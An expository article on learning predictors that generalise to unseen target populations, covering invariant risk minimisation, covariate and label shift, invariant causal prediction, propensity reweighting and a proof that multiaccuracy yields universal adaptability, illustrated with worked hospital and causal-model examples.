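# Invariant risk minimisation, covariate shift and multicalibration: learning one predictor for unknown target populations

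## Predicting for populations not seen in training

Supervised machine learning builds a predictor, which is a function that takes inputs X (the pixels of a photograph, the entries in a patient's record) and returns a guess at an outcome Y (which animal is in the picture, whether the patient will be back in hospital within a month). A learning algorithm fits this function to labelled examples, which are cases whose outcomes have already been recorded. People then use the predictor on cases whose outcomes are not yet known, and these often come from another hospital, another country or a later year. The labelled examples come from the source distribution, and the new cases come from the target distribution. When the two distributions differ, a predictor that did very well on the source can do badly on the target. The study of this problem is called out-of-distribution generalisation.

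A standard example, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), is a hypothetical image classifier trained on photographs that show most cows in green pasture and most camels in desert. It scores well in training but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. A correlation that is useful in the training data, but that there is no reason to expect elsewhere, is called a spurious correlation.

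*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives a real example of the cow thought experiment. For a cow in a pasture, a commercial recognition service gave "cow" as its top label, with confidence 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "beach" and "seashore" but not "cow". The paper then measures the effect with camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras fixed at one spot in the wild. A classifier trained on ten locations got 19% of images wrong at those locations and 41% wrong at nine new ones, although all of them were in the American Southwest and the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%. The ratio between them rose from about 2.2 to 2.5, so the scenery around the animal probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Lighting and camera position also differ between sites.

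The problem persists in better models. Fergus, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *Democratising Camera Trap AI*, report near-perfect scores for a new detector of British wildlife on images from the same sites as its training data, but expect almost any model to lose some accuracy at a new site. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have shown a similar weakness. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 questions about images with misleading context, such as a person walking with ski poles whom a model takes to be skiing. None of 15 models did better than random guessing on them, though the same models got between 64% and 85% of ordinary questions right. The questions came from a pool that GPT-4o, one of the 15, had already got wrong, which lowers at least its own score. The models also date from early 2025 or before, but *Partition-Aware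 Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still treats reliance on backgrounds as a current problem.

### Environments and risk

An environment is one of several data sources, each with its own joint distribution of X and Y. It may stand for a place, a year, a measuring instrument or an experimental condition, and many papers call it a "domain" instead. In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows in one environment stand in pasture and 90% in another, perhaps because the pictures come from different countries. This small difference shows that the link between cows and pasture varies, while the shape of a cow stays the same. Pooling and shuffling all the data, as is usual, discards this information. The handwritten digits in MNIST, for example, originally came from different writers under different conditions, but its makers shuffled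 them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers.

Comparing predictors takes a loss ℓ, a number for how bad a prediction is: for instance, 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there:

Rᵉ(f) = E[ ℓ( f(Xᵉ), Yᵉ ) ]

With the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is the error rate. Computing the risk exactly would require the whole distribution, which nobody has, so the standard method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pooled training data. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give the usual justification: if the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the average loss of a given predictor on them is an unbiased estimate of its risk under that distribution. This justification does not cover the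 risk in the target, which is an average over a different distribution.

A toy problem in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the two can differ. It has two clues, here called shape and background, each of which points to one of two labels. Each entry below is the share of cases in which the clue points to the right label.

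| Clue | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Background | 90% | 80% | 10% |

Across the two training environments combined, background predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape 75%, so ERM returns a predictor that follows the background whenever the two disagree. In the new environment, that predictor is right 10% of the time. Arjovsky and colleagues got similar results from a neural network on coloured digits built to the same proportions, with 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the new environment.

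More data from the same two environments would not have helped there, but it could help with the cows. Arjovsky (2021), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, points out that the shape of a cow goes with the label "cow" every time and the pasture only 80% or 90% of the time, so with unlimited data ERM would learn to rely on shape. In practice ERM fails because real data are limited and large neural networks tend to fit whatever is easiest. ERM can therefore fail because it has too little data, or fail however much data it has, and a method that fixes one problem may not fix the other.

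Since the target is unknown, Arjovsky and colleagues judge a predictor by its worst case over the set of all environments in which someone might use it:

worst-case risk of f = max Rᵉ(f), over every environment e in the set

If the background can be right anywhere between 0% and 100% of the time, predicting from shape has a worst-case error of 25%, while the worst-case error of predicting from background approaches 100%. Looking only at the worst training environment would not reveal this, because predicting from background has an error of at most 20% in training, against 25% for shape, and so looks better.

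Arjovsky justifies using a maximum over environments rather than an average on practical grounds. An average needs a probability for every possible environment, and people can rarely write such probabilities down, let alone compute with them. A drawback of the maximum is that one very noisy environment can dominate it, and two predictors that tie there then count as equal even if one is worse in an easier environment. Arjovsky also grants that ERM is about the best anyone can do if future environments are random draws from the same pool as the training ones, and the user cares about average performance and knows nothing else about the problem.

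The set of environments also needs limits. Suppose it contains two environments with the same inputs but opposite binary labels. A predictor with error rate ε in one has error rate 1 − ε in the other, so its worst-case error is at least one half, and no method can guarantee better than random guessing. Arjovsky therefore calls the problem "unsolvable without assumptions on the task at hand". *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a more abstract setting, where a learner that is allowed some errors still needs an assumption relating the observed data to the test data.

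### What the developer knows about the target

How much one has to assume depends on what data is available from the target population. For example, a model that predicts readmission might be trained on hospital A's records but intended for use at hospital B.

If B can supply some records with outcomes, the developer can continue training on them and check whether the old relation between record and outcome still holds. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) calls this transfer learning. If B supplies records without outcomes, the setting is domain adaptation. The developer can then see that B's patients are older, but not whether older patients fare differently at B than at A.

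In domain generalisation, the developer has no data from B during training and may not even know that the model will be used there. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) observes that one must then assume the training and test environments share some statistical property, and that methods differ in which property they assume.

In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) describe target-independent learning, which trains one predictor for many target populations and uses data from a target only after training. Their motivation is practical, because statisticians often apply findings from one hospital to another by reweighting the first hospital's records, which requires a new sample and a new statistical model for every receiving hospital. With a single predictor, a receiving hospital that wants to estimate its average outcome only has to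 run the predictor on its own unlabelled records and average the results.

### Conditional expectation, density ratio and calibration

The remaining definitions use invented numbers for the two hospitals, and X is only the patient's age group. At hospital A, the source, 80% of patients are younger and 20% are older; 10% of the younger patients and 30% of the older patients return within a month. At hospital B, the target, 40% are younger and 60% are older.

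The conditional expectation E[Y | X = x] is the average outcome among cases with inputs x. With Y = 1 for a readmission and 0 otherwise, it is 0.10 for younger patients at A and 0.30 for older ones. It is also the best prediction from X under squared loss. For older patients, predicting 0.30 has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Predicting 0.50 has an expected loss of 0.25, which is higher by (0.50 − 0.30)² = 0.04. However, as Gopalan and Hu (2025) explain in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, we observe only single outcomes, never the conditional expectation itself.

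The density ratio measures how much more likely a data point is under one distribution than under another. Write s(x) and t(x) for the shares of source and target cases with inputs x. The ratio t(x)/s(x) is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for younger patients and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for older ones. For any function g of the inputs,

Σ t(x) · g(x) = Σ s(x) · [t(x)/s(x)] · g(x)

The left side is the average of g over the target, and the right side is an average over the source with each case weighted by its density ratio. The only step is to multiply and divide by s(x), which requires s(x) to be above zero wherever t(x) is. For example, no weighting can make data from a hospital with no older patients represent a hospital that has them.

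Let g be the readmission rate. The unweighted average at A is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.30 = 0.22, which is B's readmission rate if each age group is readmitted as often at B as at A. In that case the difference between the hospitals is a covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same.

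A predictor f is calibrated if the average outcome among cases given prediction v is v, that is, E[Y | f(X) = v] = v. In Gopalan and Hu's example, when a calibrated forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain, it rains on 60% of such days. Calibration alone is a weak property. A predictor that returns 0.14 for every patient is perfectly calibrated at A but useless for telling patients apart, and it is not calibrated at B, where 22% of patients come back. A predictor that returns 0.10 for younger patients and 0.30 for older ones is calibrated at both hospitals under the same proviso. Its average prediction at B is 0.22, which matches the actual rate, although it uses no outcomes recorded there. Multicalibration requires calibration within many subgroups at once, so it rules out predicting 0.14 for everyone if the age groups are among those subgroups.

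### What has to stay constant

The estimates in the hospital example are correct only if patients in the same age group return at the same rate at both hospitals. Suppose instead that older patients at B return at a rate of 50%, say because more of them live alone. B's true rate is then 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.34, while the reweighted average and the age-based predictor both still give 0.22. The developer could not have detected this error from A's records or from unlabelled records from B.

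Data from a second source hospital might show that the outcome rate for older patients differs between hospitals. If so, age alone is not a safe basis for prediction, but the rate may be stable for patients grouped by some other description, perhaps age together with living alone. Invariant risk minimisation is meant to find such a description automatically from the differences between training environments.

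One predictor can serve target populations that nobody has sampled only if some relation stays constant across populations. If two sources disagree about a relation by more than chance would explain, that relation is not constant. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the next hospital may still differ. Two hospitals with similar patients and the same discharge policy would agree on many relations that do not hold anywhere else.

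## Covariate shift and the other things that may stay constant

The joint distribution of inputs and outcome splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

When two environments differ, at least one factor in each product must differ. An invariance assumption is a claim that something else stays the same. Of the six common ones, two concern the full inputs X and four concern only a representation Φ, a function of the inputs that keeps some information and discards the rest. In the formulas, e and f stand for any two environments.

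### Assumptions about the full inputs

The covariate shift of the hospital example is, as a formula:

Pᵉ(Y | X) = Pᶠ(Y | X)

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) offer gene splicing as a plausible case. Cells cut and rejoin the transcript of a gene, and a predictor can learn to predict the resulting pattern from the genomic sequence. Sequences differ between species, but the basic splicing machinery has probably stayed much the same through evolution, so a given sequence should lead to the same pattern in any species. Even then, a rule learned on one species may need adjusting for another. With limited data, learning algorithms favour simple functions that fit well where most source cases lie, and most target cases may lie elsewhere.

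The covariate shift assumption fails when we diagnose a disease from a test result and the disease becomes more common. Suppose a test is positive for 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people. In a clinic where 10% of patients are sick, 9% of all patients are sick with a positive result and another 9% are healthy with a positive result, so half of those who test positive are sick. In a clinic where 50% are sick, the two shares are 45% and 5%, so 90% of those who test positive are sick. P(Y | X) therefore differs between the clinics even though P(X | Y) is the same.

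What stayed the same at the two clinics is the distribution of test results among people in a given state of health. This is label shift:

Pᵉ(X | Y) = Pᶠ(X | Y)

A developer who knew the share of sick patients at the new clinic could correct the prediction with Bayes' rule, P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y) / P(X). In target-independent learning, nobody knows that share when training the predictor.

The label shift assumption fails when the process that produces the inputs changes. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, discuss a model that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. Its performance varied considerably between clinics, and the possible reasons included room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops. Photographs of two patients with the same condition would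 therefore differ between clinics.

Covariate shift and label shift rarely hold at the same time. At the two invented hospitals of the previous section, P(Y | X) was constant but P(X | Y) was not, since older patients made up 43% of the readmitted at hospital A (0.06 of 0.14) and 82% at hospital B (0.18 of 0.22). If every combination of input and outcome can occur, both conditional distributions can stay constant only when the joint distribution does.

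### Assumptions about a representation

If lighting is what spoils the retina photographs, a representation that records damaged blood vessels and ignores brightness might still behave the same way at every clinic. There are several versions of "the same way". The simplest is that the representation has the same distribution everywhere:

Pᵉ(Φ(X)) = Pᶠ(Φ(X))

Many domain adaptation methods look for features whose distribution is the same in every domain. Wang and Veitch describe a case where this is plausible, in which a model predicts whether readers will find a product review helpful. Upbeat people write differently and are more willing to call a review helpful, and they may be more common among people who discuss books than among people who discuss electronics. Features of the text that are unrelated to mood could still have the same distribution for both products. This alone doesn't guarantee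 good predictions, because the relation between the text and the readers' verdicts may still differ between the products.

The condition does harm when the share of positive cases changes. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a problem where half of the source cases and 90% of the target cases are positive. If a classifier calls half of the source cases positive, equal feature distributions force it to call half of the target cases positive too. It can then be right on at most 60% of the target, made up of the 50% it calls positive and the 10% that are negative. (The paper prints 20%, which looks like a slip.) Ordinary training on the source would have given a classifier that also works on the target.

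A second version holds the outcome fixed and requires the representation to have the same distribution among cases with that outcome:

Pᵉ(Φ(X) | Y) = Pᶠ(Φ(X) | Y)

This condition suits the retina example, since patients with the disease should have similar numbers of damaged vessels at every clinic. It fails in the example of the two hospitals, where age predicts readmission equally well at both, but older patients make up 43% of readmitted patients at one and 82% at the other. Arjovsky and colleagues show that if the inputs take finitely many values, the outcome is binary and noisy, and only P(X) changes, then for almost every pair of input distributions no informative representation meets the condition, even though a predictor that uses all of X would be stable.

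One can also turn the condition around and require that the representation predict the outcome in the same way everywhere:

Pᵉ(Y | Φ(X)) = Pᶠ(Y | Φ(X))

Wang and Veitch give the example of diagnosing a disease from many medical tests. Some tests reflect causes of the disease and others reflect its effects, and patient demographics influence the results in ways that vary between hospitals. The distribution of the disease given its causes may still be the same at every hospital. For the single test at the two clinics, no representation Φ meets the condition. If Φ keeps the test result, the chance of disease after a positive result is 50% at one clinic and 90% at the other. If Φ discards it, the share of sick patients still differs, from 10% at the first clinic to 50% at the second.

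The last version, which IRM uses, is about the average outcome only:

Eᵉ[Y | Φ(X) = h] = Eᶠ[Y | Φ(X) = h], for every value h that occurs in both environments

Suppose the outcome is a patient's blood pressure next month, and one hospital has a less precise measuring device. The readings spread out more at that hospital, but their average for a given kind of patient is the same, so the condition holds. It fails if the device reads five points too high. Arjovsky and colleagues chose the average because, under squared loss and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification), the best prediction from Φ is the conditional expectation. If the conditional expectation is the same in two environments, the same predictor is best in both, even if outcomes are noisier in one.

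Representations also have a practical advantage over raw inputs, because the condition applies only to values that occur in both environments. Two cameras will never produce the same photograph pixel for pixel, so a condition on the raw inputs would leave almost nothing to compare, whereas a representation such as the count of damaged vessels takes the same values at every clinic.

### Which assumptions imply which

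When Φ keeps all the information in X, constant P(Y | Φ(X)) is covariate shift and constant P(Φ(X) | Y) is label shift. Under label shift, P(Φ(X) | Y) is also constant for every other Φ, because if the distribution of whole photographs given the disease is fixed, so is the distribution of anything computed from them. Under covariate shift, P(Y | Φ(X)) can vary when Φ discards information. For example, the readmission rate given age is the same at the two hospitals, but the rate without conditioning on age is 14% at one and 22% at the other.

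Assuming that some representation Φ has a constant P(Y | Φ(X)) is weaker than assuming covariate shift. For a particular Φ, though, P(Y | Φ(X)) may vary even when covariate shift holds. IRM is for the case where covariate shift does not hold but P(Y | Φ(X)) is still constant for some Φ.

Constant P(Y | Φ(X)) implies constant E[Y | Φ(X)], since a distribution determines its average. The reverse holds for outcomes coded 0 or 1, where the average is the probability of a 1, but not for outcomes such as blood pressure. Constant P(Φ(X)) implies nothing about the outcome. If P(Y) is constant, constant P(Φ(X) | Y) fixes the joint distribution of Φ(X) and Y, and so implies all the other conditions on Φ. If P(Y) changes, constant P(Φ(X) | Y) and constant P(Y | Φ(X)) usually can't both hold, as at the two clinics.

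None of the conditions on Φ is enough by itself. A representation that discards all information about X has the same P(Φ(X)) and P(Φ(X) | Y) in every population, and the same E[Y | Φ(X)] if the average outcome doesn't vary between populations. Any method built on these conditions therefore also has to reward accurate prediction.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, remark that IRM and its successors work in much the same setting as covariate shift. If one treats Φ(X) as the input, a constant P(Y | Φ(X)) is the covariate shift assumption. The main difference they see is that in the newer work the distribution of Φ(X) changes between separate, labelled environments, whereas in the older work it changes from training to test in general. They also note that Arjovsky and colleagues assume only that the average of Y given Φ(X) is constant, while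 several later methods assume more, such as a constant spread. Anyone who already knew the right Φ could discard the rest of the input and use methods made for covariate shift, but finding Φ is the hard part.

### An example with three variables

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the search for Φ with a small example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

X₁ ← noise with variance σ²

Y ← X₁ + noise with variance σ²

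X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

The noise terms are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero. σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The task is to predict Y by least squares from X₁, X₂, or both.

Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 whatever σ² is. Regressing Y on X₂ alone gives the covariance of X₂ and Y divided by the variance of X₂, which is 2σ²/(2σ² + 1). When both inputs are used, X₁ differs from Y by noise of variance σ², and X₂ differs from Y by noise of variance 1. The best combination weights each input in proportion to the inverse of its noise variance, so the coefficients are 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂. The residual variance is the variance of Y that the prediction leaves unexplained.

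| Inputs | Coefficients, σ² = 10 | Coefficients, σ² = 20 | Residual variance, σ² = 10 | Residual variance, σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| X₂ | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Only the regression on X₁ has a stable coefficient. It is also the least accurate in training, with ten to twenty times the squared error of the others, so a developer who compared training errors would reject it. ERM on equal amounts of data from both environments gives coefficients of 0.06 on X₁ and 0.94 on X₂, and weighting the environments differently only moves the coefficient on X₂ between 0.91 and 0.95. If something sets X₂ to one million in a new environment, the ERM predictor is wrong by about 940,000, while the prediction from X₁ is as good as before. Because X₂ could take any value, a linear predictor has finite worst-case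 risk only if it ignores X₂.

The conditions on Φ give very different verdicts on this example:

| What Φ keeps | Distribution of Φ | Φ given Y | Y given Φ | Average of Y given Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | changes | changes | changes | constant |
| X₂ | changes | constant | changes | changes |
| X₁ and X₂ | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| Only the sign of X₁ | constant | changes | changes | changes |

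Requiring a feature's distribution to match across environments rules out X₁, whose variance doubles, and every other linear combination of X₁ and X₂, since all of their variances grow with σ². The sign of X₁ meets this requirement, because X₁ is positive half the time in both environments, but it does not predict Y stably. When X₁ is positive, Y averages 2.5 in one environment and 3.6 in the other.

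Matching feature distributions given Y does worse, because it selects X₂. In both training environments X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1, so the match is perfect, and nothing in the data warns that X₂ might arise differently elsewhere. Matching residuals also points the wrong way. The residual variance for X₁ goes from 10 to 20, while for X₂ it barely moves. Of all these conditions, only a constant average accepts X₁. (It also accepts the empty set of inputs, because Y averages zero in both environments, so accuracy has to decide between the two.)

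### Structural equations and interventions

The arrows in the example express causation as well as equality. A structural equation model lists, for each variable, a function that produces it from its direct causes (its parents) and an independent noise term. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations and leaves the others unchanged. Setting X₂ to zero replaces the equation for X₂ and has no effect on Y. If we treated X₂ = Y + noise as an ordinary equation, we could rewrite it as Y = X₂ − noise and wrongly conclude that setting X₂ to zero also changes Y.

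On this view, environments result from different interventions on one underlying model. Arjovsky and colleagues count an intervention as valid if the causal graph still has no loops, the average of Y given its parents stays the same, and the variance of Y given its parents stays within a finite range. Without a limit on the variance, no predictor could have a finite worst-case risk. They state that a predictor is invariant across all valid environments exactly when it predicts from the parents of Y alone, and that this is also the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk. An intervention can set any effect of Y to an arbitrary value, so a predictor that relies on an effect of Y can do badly in some valid environment.

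Causation is only one source of stable relations. Arjovsky and colleagues mention the ideal gas law, which holds across experimental conditions although it is hard to say which of pressure, volume and temperature causes the others.

### Invariant causal prediction

If the causes of Y predict it in the same way everywhere, then one can look for causes by looking for stable predictions. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure. In its linear form it assumes that there is a set S of inputs for which

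Yᵉ = μ + γ · X_Sᵉ + εᵉ

with the same intercept μ and coefficients γ in every environment, and with noise ε that is independent of the inputs in S and has the same distribution in every environment. The parents of Y form such a set if no environment intervenes on Y itself and no unrecorded variable disturbs the relation between Y and its parents.

The procedure tests every subset of the inputs. A fast version of the test regresses Y on the subset in the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in every environment. The procedure then returns the inputs common to all subsets that pass, so if only {A, B} and {A, C} pass, it returns {A}.

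Taking the intersection guarantees that, with probability at least 95%, every input in the answer is a true cause, provided each test wrongly rejects a valid subset at most 5% of the time. Under that condition, the true set of causes passes its test with at least that probability, and whenever it passes, the intersection lies inside it. The user does not need to know what changed between environments or how. In 100 simulated scenarios, the procedure kept its rate of false inclusions to 5%, while each competing method's rate reached 40% or more in some scenarios. The drawback is that it misses some true causes. It was the best method at recovering exactly the right set in 23 scenarios, against 54 for LiNGAM, a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise.

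With only one environment, the empty set always passes, so the answer is empty. Adding environments eliminates more subsets, so with enough data the answer can only grow. Peters and colleagues prove that it grows to the full set of parents if, for example, a separate experiment fixes each input at a value other than its usual mean.

The search takes a lot of computation, because even 30 inputs have over a billion subsets. For data on 6,170 yeast genes, Peters and colleagues first picked ten candidate causes for each gene and tested only subsets of up to three, which leaves 176 subsets per gene. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, cite a proof that finding an exactly invariant subset is NP-hard, so a fast method for all cases is unlikely to exist. They also report that the intersection is often empty in practice. Their alternative estimates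 the probability that each input belongs to the invariant set, and they ran an approximate version on 6,169 yeast genes without preselection. Their method also requires P(Y | X_S) to be constant, but they do not claim that the inputs it finds are causes.

The assumption of identical noise is a more basic limit. If it fails, Peters and colleagues expect that the procedure will often reject every subset and return nothing, which is harmless. The three-variable example shows that it can also return a wrong answer. With a few hundred cases from each environment, the test would easily reject {X₁} and the empty set, because the residual variance doubles. It would usually accept {X₂} and {X₁, X₂}, whose residual variances are almost equal. The procedure would then return their intersection, X₂, which is an effect of Y. This happens because the noise in Y changed, which the procedure assumes it does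 not but the IRM paper's definition of valid environments allows.

Finally, the procedure needs inputs that could be causes. A pixel does not cause anything a classifier is meant to predict, and no subset of pixels represents "cow". Instead of choosing a subset, Arjovsky and colleagues therefore learn a function Φ, which can combine pixels into something more meaningful.

### Is P(Y | X) usually stable?

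Whether anyone needs a weaker assumption than covariate shift depends on how often P(Y | X) changes. Schölkopf and colleagues relate this to whether X causes Y or Y causes X. They assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect is independent of how often each value of the cause occurs, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. If X causes Y, P(Y | X) should stay the same when P(X) changes, which is covariate shift. If Y causes X, P(X | Y) should stay the same instead, and P(Y | X) changes whenever P(Y) does. They call predicting an effect from its cause causal, and predicting a cause from its effect anticausal.

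Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) say in *Generalization in anti-causal learning* that most machine learning tasks are anticausal, meaning that they predict a cause from its effect. For example, a person's intention to write a 7 moves the hand, which produces the image from which a classifier must recover the 7. If most tasks are like this, covariate shift is the wrong default assumption.

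The IRM paper makes the opposite case in a closing dialogue between two fictional students. One argues that image classifiers learn to predict human annotations, and that annotators look at the image before choosing a label, so the image causes the label. If annotators everywhere work in the same way, P(Y | X) is stable, which would help explain why ERM does so well on standard benchmarks. The other student replies that not all labels are derived from the input. For example, the input may be an X-ray and the label the result of a biopsy on the same patient.

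Much of this disagreement is about what the label means. For example, people might be equally likely to produce a certain stroke when writing a 1 or a 7. If the label is the digit the writer meant, half of these strokes are 7s in a balanced collection, but 90% are 7s in a collection with nine 7s for every 1. If the label is the choice of an annotator who sees only the image, the proportion labelled 7 doesn't depend on the mix of digits. For a clearly written 7, the two labels agree and hardly depend on the mix. Anticausal prediction is therefore a problem mainly where the input leaves doubt about the outcome, which is common in medicine and rare in photographs of cows. The argument from annotation also has a weakness, because annotators in different places may follow different conventions.

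In an anticausal problem where Y causes every input, no input is a parent of Y, so the advice to predict from causes alone leaves nothing to predict from. Jiang and Veitch point this out in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, and they respond by restricting how environments can differ. They allow only the distribution of a hidden common cause to change, rather than allowing arbitrary interventions. A predictor can then safely use the effects of Y that the hidden cause does not affect.

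Wang and Veitch make the same kind of assumption and work out which condition on Φ matches each causal structure. In their setting, a hidden variable affects both the outcome and a nuisance factor, such as lighting, and only the distribution of the hidden variable changes. A representation unaffected by the nuisance factor has a constant P(Φ(X) | Y) in the retina example, a constant P(Φ(X)) in the review example and a constant P(Y | Φ(X)) in the example with many medical tests. They prove that every structure fitting their definition belongs to one of these three families. Enforcing the wrong condition may make a predictor depend more on the nuisance factor.

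This matters for IRM because the anticausal family usually has no useful representation with a constant E[Y | Φ(X)] once P(Y) changes. Wang and Veitch note that the coloured digits used to demonstrate IRM are anticausal, and they found that IRM failed on a simplified version when label shares differed between environments. The remedy is to weight the cases so that every environment has the same label shares. They say that IRM users routinely do this, often without documenting it, as if it were a technical detail.

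### Variables that nobody recorded

Even if X causes Y, the covariate shift assumption can fail because the records leave something out. In one version of the hospital example, older patients returned more often at B because more of them lived alone. If older patients who live alone return 60% of the time at both hospitals and other older patients 20%, and 25% of older patients live alone at A and 75% at B, then their overall return rates are 30% at A and 50% at B, as in that example. This is a covariate shift if the records include both age and living situation, but a concept shift if they omit living situation, because P(Y | X) then differs between the hospitals.

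In general, for an unrecorded variable U,

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, U = u) · P(U = u | X), summed over the values u

and P(Y | X) can change through P(U | X) alone, even if P(Y | X, U) is the same everywhere. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, sort the familiar kinds of shift by what U affects. If U affects X, and Y depends on U only through X, a change in U produces covariate shift. If U affects Y and Y causes X, it produces label shift. If U affects both X and Y directly, then P(X), P(Y), P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) can all change at once. The only thing sure to stay constant is P(X, Y | U), which is no help to a developer who has no data on U.

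Reddy and colleagues simulate environments that differ in the mean of U. Within each environment Y rises with X, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downward. They report similar behaviour from IRM and two related methods. Adding an input that carried information about U improved predictions in new environments, even though that input was not a cause of Y.

That result is hard to reconcile with the rule of using only causes, but it fits a finding by Nastl and Hardt that Reddy and colleagues set out to explain. On 16 tabular datasets, models that used every available input did better than models restricted to causal inputs, both on the source and on new distributions. A non-causal input may be unreliable for the same reason as X₂, but it may also be the only information in the data about an unrecorded variable that has changed.

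## Multicalibration under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, a developer can estimate a target population's average outcome either by reweighting the source records or by averaging a predictor's output over the target's unlabelled records. Kim and colleagues found a condition under which a single predictor estimates the average for every target about as well as reweighting the source records specifically for that target.

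### Propensity score reweighting

Reweighting requires the density ratio t(x)/s(x). With two age groups, counting is enough to find it. With ten inputs, hardly any two patients have the same values, so statisticians use a model instead. They mix source and target records and train a classifier to predict which population each record came from. The propensity score p(x) is the probability that a record with inputs x came from the source. If the mix contains equal numbers from both populations, then

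t(x)/s(x) = (1 − p(x)) / p(x)

In an equal mix of records from the invented hospitals A and B, two thirds of the younger patients and one quarter of the older patients come from A. These fractions give density ratios of 0.5 and 3, the same as before.

In practice the analyst chooses a class Σ of possible propensity models, most often logistic regressions, and fits the best member σ. The estimate is the average of the source outcomes, each weighted by (1 − σ(x))/σ(x). If Σ contains the true propensity score, the estimate has no systematic error. Otherwise the weights are off by an average of

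Δ(σ) = E_source | (1 − σ(X))/σ(X) − t(X)/s(X) |

which Kim and colleagues call the misspecification error. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the estimate can be wrong by at most Δ(σ), apart from sampling noise.

The method has long been used in medicine and economics, for instance in studies of hormone therapy, HIV treatment and job training. Apart from needing a new model for every target, its main weakness is that it can produce large weights. A source record with a propensity score of 0.01 gets a weight of 99, so a few unusual records can dominate the estimate.

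### Multiaccuracy, multicalibration and universal adaptability

Averaging predictions over the target does not require the weights, but a predictor that is right on average in the source, such as the one that returns 0.14 for every patient, can be wrong in the target. The predictor needs to be right on average under many weightings of the source.

Let H be a class of grouping functions h(x). A predictor f is multiaccurate for H, with tolerance α, if

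| E_source[ h(X) · (Y − f(X)) ] | ≤ α, for every h in H

If h is 1 for older patients and 0 for everyone else, this limits the average error on older patients. If h is a density ratio, it limits the average error in the corresponding target population.

Multicalibration requires the same among cases with the same prediction:

E_source[ h(X) · (Y − v) | f(X) = v ] ≈ 0, for every h in H and every value v

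For example, suppose a predictor gives 0.5 to older patients admitted on some weekdays and 0.1 to an equal number admitted on others, although 30% of each set return. Its average prediction for older patients is correct, so it can be multiaccurate for the two age groups. It is not multicalibrated, because only 30% of the older patients with a prediction of 0.5 return.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration in 2018 as a fairness condition, to stop a predictor from being systematically wrong about a minority while looking well calibrated overall. Kim and colleagues use the name "multicalibration" for multiaccuracy, a weaker condition, and explain in a footnote that it is enough for their main theorem. *HappyMap* (2023), which generalises multicalibration to other kinds of error, makes the same observation.

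Universal adaptability is the property they want the predictor to have. A predictor f is universally adaptable for Σ, with slack β, if for every target

| E_target[Y] − E_target[f(X)] | ≤ (error of reweighting with the best σ in Σ) + β

### Proof that multiaccuracy is enough

In the theorem, H is the set of all weights h(x) = (1 − σ(x))/σ(x), where σ is a model in Σ. If f is multiaccurate for H with tolerance α, then f is universally adaptable with slack α + Δ(σ) for every σ in Σ.

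The proof is short. Write w(x) for the true density ratio t(x)/s(x). First, turn the error in the target into a weighted error in the source:

E_target[ Y − f(X) ] = E_source[ w(X) · (Y − f(X)) ]

This is the reweighting identity applied to the difference between E[Y | X = x] and f(x). That difference must be the same function of x in both populations, which the covariate shift assumption guarantees.

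Next, choose any σ in Σ, let h be its weights, and split w into h and the remainder w − h:

E_source[ w · (Y − f) ] = E_source[ h · (Y − f) ] + E_source[ (w − h) · (Y − f) ]

Multiaccuracy limits the first term to α. In the second term, Y and f(X) both lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1, and the term is at most the average of |w − h|, which is Δ(σ). Therefore

| E_target[Y] − E_target[f(X)] | ≤ α + Δ(σ)

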